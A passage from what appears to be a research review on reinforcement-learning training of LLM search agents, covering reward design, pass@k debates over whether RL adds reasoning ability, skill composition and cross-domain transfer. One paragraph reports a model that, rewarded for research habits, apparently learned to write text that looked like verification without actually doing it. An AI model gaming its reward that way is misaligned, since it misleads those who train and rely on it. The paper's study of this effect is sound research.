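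Scores on the exam have risen much further since June 2025, when Kimi-Researcher's 26.9% was a record. Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam*, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

### Six decisions

A search agent's final score reflects many choices. The November survey *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates six decisions that training can affect and describes what studies have measured about each, along with the limits of that evidence.

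| Decision | What studies have measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to look anything up | Accuracy and cost when a model chooses whether to use a tool | Whether it can forecast the benefit beforehand |
| How to word the query | How much useful material the query retrieves | Whether the query keeps the intended meaning |
| Where to look next | Coverage and variety of sources | Whether the agent finds the evidence it needs |
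| Whether the evidence is good enough | Detection of unsupported claims and missing evidence | Judgement of a source's reliability |
| How to combine evidence and revise a belief | Accuracy of answers, including with altered facts | Whether the evidence caused the answer |
| What to do after each result | Accuracy and efficiency under different budgets | Whether the next action responds to the result |

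Planning has no row of its own. It would show up mostly in the choice of where to look next and what to do after each result, and the open questions about these two decisions are the ones that matter here. The trained Search-R1 system answers more accurately, but that doesn't show which of the six decisions improved.

Huang and colleagues propose a more direct test. The researcher keeps the question, the run so far and the remaining budget fixed, changes only the latest result, and checks whether the agent's next action changes appropriately. DeepResearcher's published example of cross-checking would be a good candidate, since a researcher could replace the page that gave the answer with an official record in one copy of the run and an anonymous forum post in another. If the agent checks the same amount in both copies, it has a habit of checking, which may be useful, but it is not weighing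 its sources. A test for planning could instead vary the number of look-ups left, as in the archive problem.

### What changes the score

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods using the same code and 9,000 questions. One used Search-R1's outcome reward with GRPO. The other three also gave credit for individual steps. One of them, IGPO, rewards a step according to how much it raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

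The text collection mattered more than the method. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which Search-R1 also used, lacked evidence for 3,321 of the questions. The agent with the plain outcome reward still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, probably from memory or by guessing. An agent learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, but 866 of these questions had both successful and failed attempts, so nearly a tenth of the training set gave rewards that probably had little to do with finding evidence. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than the differences between methods. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the questions that lacked evidence, the choice of collection made almost no difference.

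Training with the outcome reward alone gave the highest average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and query format. Credit for individual steps changed behaviour, sometimes in unhelpful ways. In one test, the agent trained with the outcome reward alone averaged two searches per question, and 4% of the documents it retrieved repeated earlier ones. The IGPO agent averaged three searches, and 40% of its documents were repeats. The GiGPO agent averaged 1.67 searches. GiGPO gives more reward to actions near the end of a run, much as Moonshot AI's formula does.

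Zhao and colleagues also checked whether training had improved the queries themselves. They took runs from each trained agent, stopped at every search step, and had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. Then they compared the share of the necessary documents that each query retrieved. This is similar to the tests Huang and colleagues recommend, except that it changes the model while keeping the history fixed.

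| Training method | Trained agent's queries | Untrained model's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 37.2% | 41.7% |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% |

In three of the four cases, the untrained model's queries found more of what was needed. The agent trained with the outcome reward learned to retrieve fewer repeats than the untrained model, so it may have given up some precision for variety. Even so, by this measure it had not learned to write better queries, despite its high final score.

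Allowing more tool calls did not help either. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 4 to 32 in both training and testing, three of the four methods scored about 5% lower. This may not count against the approach behind ASearcher, because Gao and colleagues built their questions to need longer runs, while almost all of those Zhao and colleagues used can be answered within eight searches. The controlled comparison also used only a local text collection, because web searches would have cost too much.

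### Counting behaviours before and after training

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, measured how often a model showed research habits before and after reinforcement learning. To choose which habits to count, they took 500 questions that a strong model had answered correctly and a weak one had not, and had language models compare the two models' runs. Four habits stood out in the successful runs, and planning was not one of them. The four were verifying information across sources, judging a source's authority, adapting the search to earlier results, and recovering from mistakes.

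They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than DeepResearcher's, with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a benchmark of questions about the contents of websites, rose from 15.3% to 26.1%, but some habits it had before training became rarer. The share of runs with verification fell from 28.3% to 25.2%, judging the authority of sources fell from 18.1% to 9.8%, and recovery from mistakes fell from 39.7% to 11.2%. The drop in recovery is ambiguous, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to recover from. A language model counted these behaviours, and training a larger model might have given different results.

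Rewarding the habits directly did not work well. When Jin, Paladugu and Xiong added 0.1 to the reward for each of the four that appeared in a run, verification rose to 67.3% and recovery from mistakes to 86.5%. On GAIA, however, the model scored 7.8, against 16.3 with the outcome reward alone. The researchers suspect that it learned to write sentences that looked like checking and correcting without doing the work. (It did score slightly higher on Humanity's Last Exam, 4.4 against 3.9.)

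Teaching the habits by imitation first worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on runs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that contained all four habits, then applied reinforcement learning with the ordinary outcome reward. Its accuracy on WebWalkerQA reached 37.2%. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model only on runs that had ended in a correct answer, and another only on runs that had ended in a wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the first copy averaged 11.3 on three web benchmarks and the second 9.3. Afterwards they scored 23.6 and 23.5. The wrong answers made almost no difference to the final score, presumably because reinforcement learning corrected them and the habits gave it more varied runs to learn from.

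## Whether training creates the reasoning or brings out what was already there

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong taught their small model research habits by having it imitate examples, but DeepResearcher was trained without such examples. Its habits came either from its earlier training or from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning teaches a model something it could not already do. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check thousands of answers quickly.

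### What predicting text can teach

Grammar and familiar phrases are enough to predict most words well, but a few words require inference. One example is the name that follows "Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, and Dev is younger than Carla. The youngest is". A model that has learned only that one of the four names must follow gives each a probability of ¼, so its loss on that word is −log ¼, or about 1.39. A model that works out the order might give "Dev" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. A shortcut such as picking the last new name would do equally well here but fail on passages that list people in another order. Over a very large collection of text, training therefore favours parameters that carry out something like the real inference.

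Written solutions make reasoning easier to learn. The model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it may be unable to give the result of a long calculation straight after the question. If the author wrote out the steps, each one is a short inference from those before it. A model that can predict such steps can also write them, then use what it has written to work out the next step. Plans and proofs work the same way. Corrections do too, because a model that can detect an author's mistake will be better at predicting the author's retraction of it.

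Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested what prediction alone can achieve by training a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved nearly all new problems of that length, some that took 11 to 14 operations, and almost none that took 15 or more. An attempt counted only if both the steps and the answer were right. Prediction had taught the model to reason in several steps, even on some problems slightly longer than its training examples, though those examples were much tidier than text from the web.

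The best record for a model trained on ordinary text comes from OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. It solved 0.1% of them after the first stage of pretraining and 35.7% after "mid-training", a further stage of next-word prediction on selected text that included worked reasoning. The finished base model solved 51.2% without any reinforcement learning. Some of this rise probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form.

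### One attempt and many

If a base model can already reason, reinforcement learning may only make it do so more often. One way to check is to give the base model many attempts. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

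Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. This can happen on a test of two problems, for example, if training makes one approach much more common and that approach works on the first problem but fails on the second.

| | First problem, p | Second problem, p | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.01 | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 47.5% | 51% |

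Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Over one full training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

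A base model might do well at large k, when it gets many attempts, by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The researchers also compared 16 solutions from each model on only two problems, and found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the more likely of its own.

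They conclude that current reinforcement learning helps a model reach, in fewer attempts, solutions the base model could already produce. By contrast, when a smaller model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested.

The way reinforcement learning works makes this result plausible. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a success. If the probability is 0.0001, that chance falls to 0.16%. Training therefore works mainly on problems that the model already solves occasionally. Progress on those problems may raise the success rate on slightly harder ones, and then training can start to work on them too.

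It is also generous to call a model "already able" if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Somebody still has to recognise the right attempt, and outside mathematics and code there is often no easy way to do so. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. They sensibly chose values of k that are practical to run, but this means that whether an ability counts as new or just more frequent depends partly on how much computation is available.

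### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "wait"

The best-known case for training creating new reasoning comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without an imitation stage. The researchers rewarded correct final answers and the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly reflected on its work and tried alternative solutions. In one published example, it stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", announces an "aha moment" and starts again from the beginning. The researchers report a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait" at about this stage of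 training.

Reflection earned no reward of its own here, and the change in wording was reportedly abrupt, but the researchers may have partly predicted it. They left out the imitation stage because they expected unrestricted reinforcement learning to bring out new kinds of reasoning, although they present the form it took as a surprise. They also conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock. This conclusion is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues than the "aha moment" suggests. The rise in pass@1 fits either view, since the base model was already solving some of the problems.

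Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its solutions. R1-Zero did this more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. The behaviour therefore existed before that training, though these examples do not prove that the base model could reliably find and fix its own mistakes.

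They also found two reasons to be careful with evidence from training curves. GRPO, as DeepSeek used it, divides each response's effect on the model by its length. A wrong answer of 2,000 words therefore gets half the penalty per word of a wrong answer of 1,000, which favours long wrong answers. If responses get longer during training, that may partly reflect this bias rather than deeper thought. The starting score can also mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% when DeepSeek's instructions were added. A training run that began with those instructions could show a large gain just by recovering the performance that the unfamiliar wording had disrupted.

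Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the histories of many open models. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the models still almost never wrote "wait", and no similar phrase, such as "hmm" or "let me check", replaced it. The exception, a model built on Qwen3-4B, came to use "wait" about 0.3 times per thousand pieces of text.

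Most models picked up the word "Wait" from their training text. OLMo-3 rarely used it after the first stage of pretraining but wrote it about four times per thousand pieces of text after mid-training. Fourteen models whose base models lacked the word were trained to imitate written reasoning, and 13 of them adopted it. Once a model used the word, reinforcement learning could make it more frequent. In OLMo-3 the rate rose from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand, although another training recipe on the same base model produced no such increase. The frequency of "Wait" is therefore a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds. Models can improve a great deal at mathematics without using the word, and a model that starts to use it heavily probably inherited the habit from earlier training.

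### Problems that become solvable

The stronger evidence for new ability comes from problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. In 2025, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) reported that longer, carefully controlled training could expand the range of problems a model can solve. If so, some of the limits that Yue and colleagues observed may be due to short training runs. They had left open whether more training would eventually let the trained model overtake the base model when both get many attempts at each problem.

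Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make the failed problems useful for training. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to measure how hard it was for that model. They then picked 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten slightly too hard for it to solve, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

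Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved, and the trained models could solve 226 of these. The trained models still left 350 unsolved in total, so they must also have failed on 38 that the base models could solve. Since the method includes solutions from a stronger model, the result does not show that reinforcement learning could have done this alone. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation widens what a model can do, but a few dozen examples may be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

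In their comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect, but results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, though the AIME has few problems and some of the rise may come from better finishing or formatting of answers.

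Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Reinforcement learning improved their small model's pass@1 on problems of two to ten operations but not its pass@128, because pretraining had already covered those problems. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could just about solve, raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in its pretraining text. They call this range the "edge of competence". Studies will therefore tend to find that reinforcement learning only sharpens models when they test on familiar mathematics, and that it adds new abilities when they train just beyond the familiar range.

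Pretraining still had to supply a starting point. In another experiment, the model saw long problems during pretraining in one setting, such as a zoo, and only two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skill to the second setting when that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, but when it had made up 1%, the model learned to handle problems of up to 20 operations there.

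### Habits a model needs first

Familiar content may not be enough if the model lacks useful reasoning habits. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), subgoal setting (dividing a problem into intermediate aims) and backward chaining (working backwards from the desired result). Models that showed these habits at the start improved more under reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning on the habits also enabled large gains in models that had lacked them, so the researchers regard the habits as a cause of the improvement. Subgoal setting is the closest of the four to planning. The results of Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, who studied a different set of four habits, suggest that something similar holds for search agents.

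*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on several families of base model, finds that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model to explore.

It is hard to tell which habits a large model acquired from its pretraining text. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by teaching a small model two methods they had chosen. They used arithmetic with only eleven numbers, where counting starts again at zero after ten, and gave the numbers arbitrary names. Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of steps, and the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. The two methods were working forwards through the steps, which suits the first type of problem, and working backwards, which suits the second.

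The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on one or both methods, using problems of two to five steps. They then trained the copies on problems of six to nine steps, using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

| Methods taught | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

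The model that could use both methods had been picking between them at random. Within about 40 training steps it learned to match the method to the problem, and this produced most of its gain. The model that could use only the backward method went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suited it and stayed at about 12% on the others. Neither single-method model learned the other method.

The model can improve both at choosing among known methods and at carrying out a known method reliably on longer problems. The second improvement appeared only when reinforcement learning used problems harder than the imitation examples. A habit can also become more common without being new, because the model learns to choose it more often. When the researchers made 90% of the training problems suit forward reasoning, the model used it about 90% of the time. A search agent could likewise start checking more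 often if it trains on research questions that often require a second source.

### Combining skills

Most new abilities are built partly from old ones. In the archive problem, an agent might know how to read an index and how to open an archive, but never have used the first skill to guide the second. Whether training can teach the agent to combine these skills is a separate question from whether it can teach either one.

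Experiments disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. Yuan and others reported in 2025 that models which already knew how to apply two text-transforming functions, f and g, could learn through reinforcement learning to compute f(g(x)). Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three, four and five parts, but only if the imitation examples had included two-part problems. A model that had seen only the separate parts did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with the earlier result.

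*Composition-RL* (2026) supports the more optimistic view for mathematics. It trains models on pairs of problems joined so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After this training, a model with four billion parameters scored 69.39% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The skills models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. Models learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 1) before deeply nested ones, and they continued to have trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 + (3 × (7 − 1)).

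In contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had separately mastered two mathematical skills almost always failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a qualitatively new strategy.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. It represents a task as a graph in which each point is a step that uses one skill, and arrows lead from each step to the later steps that need its result. The tasks use data structures, which are ways for programs to organize information. A single-step task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might start with the same insertion, then ask the model to delete the item at position 0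 and insert 5 at position 1. The model has to keep track of the list after each change to reach the final answer, [2, 5, 4, 3].

The researchers trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model, one on single-step tasks and the other on compound tasks. Both copies trained for the same number of training steps and were rewarded only for the final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. The researchers compared three levels of difficulty.

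Training on single steps helped only slightly with compound tasks that repeated one operation. It helped little or not at all with tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, and two models from other families showed the same result. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. The model trained on single steps performed the steps themselves nearly perfectly, but its score on these tasks soon fell to almost zero as problems grew longer. Training on compound tasks worked much better at every level and preserved or improved performance on single steps.

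Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. The steps inside a long task may also look different from the ones in training. He and colleagues combine both effects in a bound:

chance of failing the compound task ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single-step training tasks and C measures how poorly those tasks cover the situations that arise in the compound task. If the model can reach every step without a mistake, C is at least the number of steps. With 20 steps, perfectly matched coverage and ε = 1%, the chance of failure is at most 20%. If some situation is ten times as common throughout the compound task as in training, C is at least 200, and the bound guarantees nothing. Transfer in the other direction is easier because a compound task begins with a single step. If a mistake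 there ruins the final answer, a model that does well on compound tasks must also do well on their first steps.

Recombining known operations was still much easier than acquiring new ones. The model trained on compound tasks improved only modestly on problems that needed skills it had not practised. Some of these problems required calculations in several dimensions. Others described a situation in words, such as a set of clinical appointments, and the model had to turn it into a formal structure first.

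These results suggest that a search agent should train on questions that require several skills together, as ASearcher's do.

### Evidence from search agents

He and colleagues also found the same asymmetry in a small test of tool use. Training on requests that needed one tool call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. The benchmark tests whether the model writes the right calls for a request, but not whether it changes its plan after seeing a result, which is the central difficulty for a search agent.

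The other experiments in this section are about mathematics, code, visual problems or artificial puzzles. Two findings about search agents fit the view that training mostly brings out existing skills. The model that Jin, Paladugu and Xiong trained was already verifying information in some of its runs, and the untrained model that Zhao and colleagues tested often wrote queries as good as those of trained agents. But neither study compared a base model with a trained search agent over hundreds of attempts.

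The results from mathematics may not carry over to search agents. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may fail to go beyond the base model partly because the tasks they studied lack repeated interaction with an environment. Search agents do have this interaction. Every page an agent opens can give it information that was not in its parameters, and an early query can lead it to situations the base model would rarely reach.

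Counting correct answers would not be enough to measure this, because models can guess or remember short factual answers more easily than working programs. A fair test would give the base model and the trained model the same harness, the same fixed collection of documents and 256 attempts at each question, and would count a correct answer only if the model had retrieved the evidence for it. If the trained model still solved questions that the base model never did, reinforcement learning would have added research ability that the base model could not match in 256 attempts.

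## Whether skill at gathering information carries over to other reasoning

A search agent that has learned to plan its look-ups might also plan better on tasks that don't involve searching. In the archive problem, reading the index is useful only because of what the agent does next. Someone proving a theorem may likewise work out an intermediate quantity to use in a later step. If training strengthens a general skill used in both, it should also improve the agent's mathematics and coding. But a search agent also learns narrower skills, such as how to word a query, that do not help it solve equations.

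How much of the skill carries over depends on how different the new task is from the training tasks, and the evidence for transfer is weaker for more different tasks. New questions of the same type are the closest. Tasks that require gathering information by other means, such as interviewing a patient, are further away. Mathematics, code and logic are further still, because the problem usually contains everything needed to solve it.

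### New questions

Search agents often do well on sets of questions they did not train on, as DeepResearcher did on Bamboogle. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, studied what a very small agent has to learn to do the same. They used a model with 32 billion parameters to teach one with 1.7 billion. The teacher answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the small model learned to imitate its successful runs. This raised the small model's score on new HotpotQA questions only from 42.3 to 47.9. The teacher had often skipped a look-up because it could recall the fact, and the small model learned to skip look-ups too, even though it could not recall the facts. When the researchers kept only runs in which the teacher looked everything up, the score rose to 57.6.

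All the training questions came from HotpotQA, but scores also rose on six other benchmarks. On Bamboogle the small model went from 50.6 to 70.6, and on Frames, another set of questions that require several sources, from 15.2 to 25.2. On LongSeAL, a harder test, it gained only about one point. The model seems to have carried over mostly the habit of looking things up. It made 2.47 queries per question, compared with 1.72 before training, and it coped better when the researchers made a tenth of its look-ups fail.

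Another experiment suggests that the small model could already reason well enough. When the researchers gave it the teacher's evidence for 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly, it got 74.7% right. They compare this with 47.9% when it had to find the evidence itself, but they report the same 47.9% for an ordinary sample of questions, so the comparison may overstate how much the evidence helped. Still, if finding evidence was the main obstacle, training that makes the model better at finding it would help little in mathematics. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test mathematics or code.

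### Other ways of gathering information

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill carries over more widely, using a method they call PAPRIKA. They assembled ten groups of text games in which the player must uncover something hidden. The groups include twenty questions, guessing a city, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and Mastermind, where the player works out a four-digit code from feedback on earlier guesses.

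Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, played most of the training games 20 times each. For each game, the researchers paired the quickest successful run with a worse one picked at random. The model first learned to imitate 17,181 successful runs. It then trained on 5,260 pairs, for a total of about 22,500 examples. The second step raises

log σ( β [ Δ(h⁺) − Δ(h⁻) ] )

where h⁺ is the better run and h⁻ the worse one. Δ(h) is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model now makes its own moves in run h than it did at the start. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Nobody marked which questions were informative, but runs with informative questions tend to finish sooner, so the training favours them.

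Training on all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47% in relative terms. The model might have achieved this by learning tricks for each game, such as a good opening word for Wordle, so the researchers ran leave-one-out tests. They trained a copy of the model on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with other groups left out.

The clearest gain was on the bandit game, in which the player gets 20 tries at choosing among several options with unknown average payoffs and must then name the best one. Success rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the model had not trained on bandits. However, the test included only one bandit task, and a reply in the wrong format counted as a failure, so part of the gain may come from following instructions better. Performance on Mastermind barely improved. This is odd because the training for that test included Wordle, which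 also gives feedback on how closely each guess matches a hidden target.

Skill at gathering information did not carry over to general reasoning. The model trained on all ten groups scored 25.3 on a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 24.6, and 32.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, down from 33.5. Tajwar and colleagues ran these tests to check whether the training had done damage, and found little or none. They found no benefit either, though the training was fairly light.

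Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a model directly for asking good questions, but not for carrying that skill over to other reasoning. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, played twenty questions about animals. Its reward for each question was the expected information gain, which CuriosiTree also calculates. GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer was for each of 200 animals. If all 200 are still possible, a question that is true of half of them gains one bit, while a question that is true of only one gains about 0.05 bits.

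After training on animals, the model was also better at identifying plants, celebrities and countries. A version trained to ask questions without first reasoning in writing improved on celebrities and countries but did worse on plants than the untrained model. Practice in reasoning therefore seems to have helped the skill carry over more reliably.

The researchers then trained a copy of the model on games about diseases and tested it on MediQ, a simulation of clinical interviews. The model asked a simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 chose the answer from the transcript, so the test measured the model's questioning rather than its diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions that had not appeared in training, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology. Each set had fewer than 100 cases, so the model gained only four correct answers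 in the first and five in the second, and chance could explain much of the improvement.

One of their experiments resembles the archive problem. They changed the reward so that each question also earned half of the information gained at the next step. With the archives, this gives

index first: 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

archive first: ¼ + ½ × ¼ = 0.375

so the index now wins. In a diagnosis puzzle where the model had to start by collecting context that was uninformative on its own, the copy with the two-step reward did much better than the copy with the one-step reward. Looking ahead helped less in ordinary twenty questions, where the most informative next question is usually good enough.

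### Mathematics, code and logic

The most direct test of far transfer comes from the Chinese company Tencent. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained its Yuanbao search agent from its own Hunyuan3 model. In the first stage, the agent trained only on search tasks, with GRPO, and its average reward on questions that require several look-ups rose from 0.50 to 0.83. Over the same stage, 15 of its 18 scores in mathematics, code, science and logic fell, and the average change across all 18 was a loss of about two points.

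The table gives some of these scores. BBEH Mini is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA.

| Benchmark | Base model | Search tasks only | Search tasks and specialist teachers | Search and general tasks, no teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 54.2 | 48.4 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| AutoCodeBench v2 (code) | 68.9 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
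| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| BBEH Mini (logic) | 40.2 | 34.6 | 47.9 | 35.2 |

To repair the damage, the team trained four more copies of the base model by reinforcement learning, one each on mathematics, code, logic and science. These specialists became teachers. In a second stage, the search agent kept training on search tasks and also attempted problems in the four subjects. For each piece of text in the agent's own answer, the specialist supplied

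advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(agent's probability)

If the agent gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is about 0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is about −1.61. Researchers call training one model to match another's probabilities like this distillation. Unlike an outcome reward, it lets the agent learn from a good step in an answer that ends up wrong.

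After the second stage, 14 of the 18 scores were above the base model's, and the search scores remained high. Practice in the four subjects did not produce this result on its own. When the team replaced the teachers with an outcome reward, only six scores were above the base model's.

The recovery doesn't show whether skill at looking things up carries over to other reasoning, because the recovered skills came from the teachers. Their training data also included AIME and GPQA problems, so two of the tests in the table used kinds of problems they had already trained on.

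The losses are better evidence, though still limited. If every score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 15 of 18 would fall only about 0.4% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because some of the benchmarks are English and Chinese versions of the same test. The individual changes are also small: a three-point drop is about one of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, or six or seven of the 198 on GPQA Diamond. All the models belong to one family, and the benchmarks that show the improvement in search are Tencent's own. Part of the reward came from models of user preferences, which may have changed how the agent writes as well as how it searches. Without a copy trained equally hard on some other narrow subject, we can't tell whether search training weakens other skills more than other narrow training would.

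Perhaps the trouble is that models learn to search late in training, when this can weaken skills they already have. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) put search into pretraining instead. They used a language model to insert queries into ordinary documents where outside information would help predict what came next, and added text retrieved with those queries. Their models, called QueryLM, learned to predict the documents and the queries but not the retrieved text. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same sizes on plain documents with about the same amount of computation.

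With search available, QueryLM did better than plain models on factual questions, and it kept this advantage after both went through the same fine-tuning on search examples. A QueryLM with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat a plain model with 3.3 billion. Without search, QueryLM did slightly worse on tests of language understanding and commonsense reasoning. After fine-tuning, the results on these tests were mixed.

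Part of the reason is probably that the 1.4-billion-parameter model saw fewer original documents in training than its plain counterpart, because more than a third of the text it processed was queries and retrieved material. Learning to rely on retrieved text also made QueryLM easier to mislead. When the researchers supplied passages edited to support a false value, such as 1889 for Albert Einstein's year of birth, it shifted towards that value more than the plain models did.

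Controlled studies in which training only on look-ups improved mathematics or code are hard to find. Kimi-Researcher's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is not evidence of this, because its training included other reasoning tasks. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closer. It uses ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving objects in a house. The model being trained compares an expert's action with one that a model proposed, and earns a reward for choosing the expert's.

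After this training alone, Qwen3-8B scored 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, up from 51.5%, a gain of only about four questions. It also had the highest average on MATH-500 of the models tested. A copy that learned to imitate the expert in the same game lost 6.9 points on GPQA, so the effect on other reasoning depended heavily on how the model learned from the game. The successful version practised judging actions, which is useful in research but is not the same as looking things up.

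Transfer from other reasoning to gathering information also looks small. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on mathematical proofs, with textbooks to learn from. This raised the model's score by 1.7 points, to 51.9%, on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

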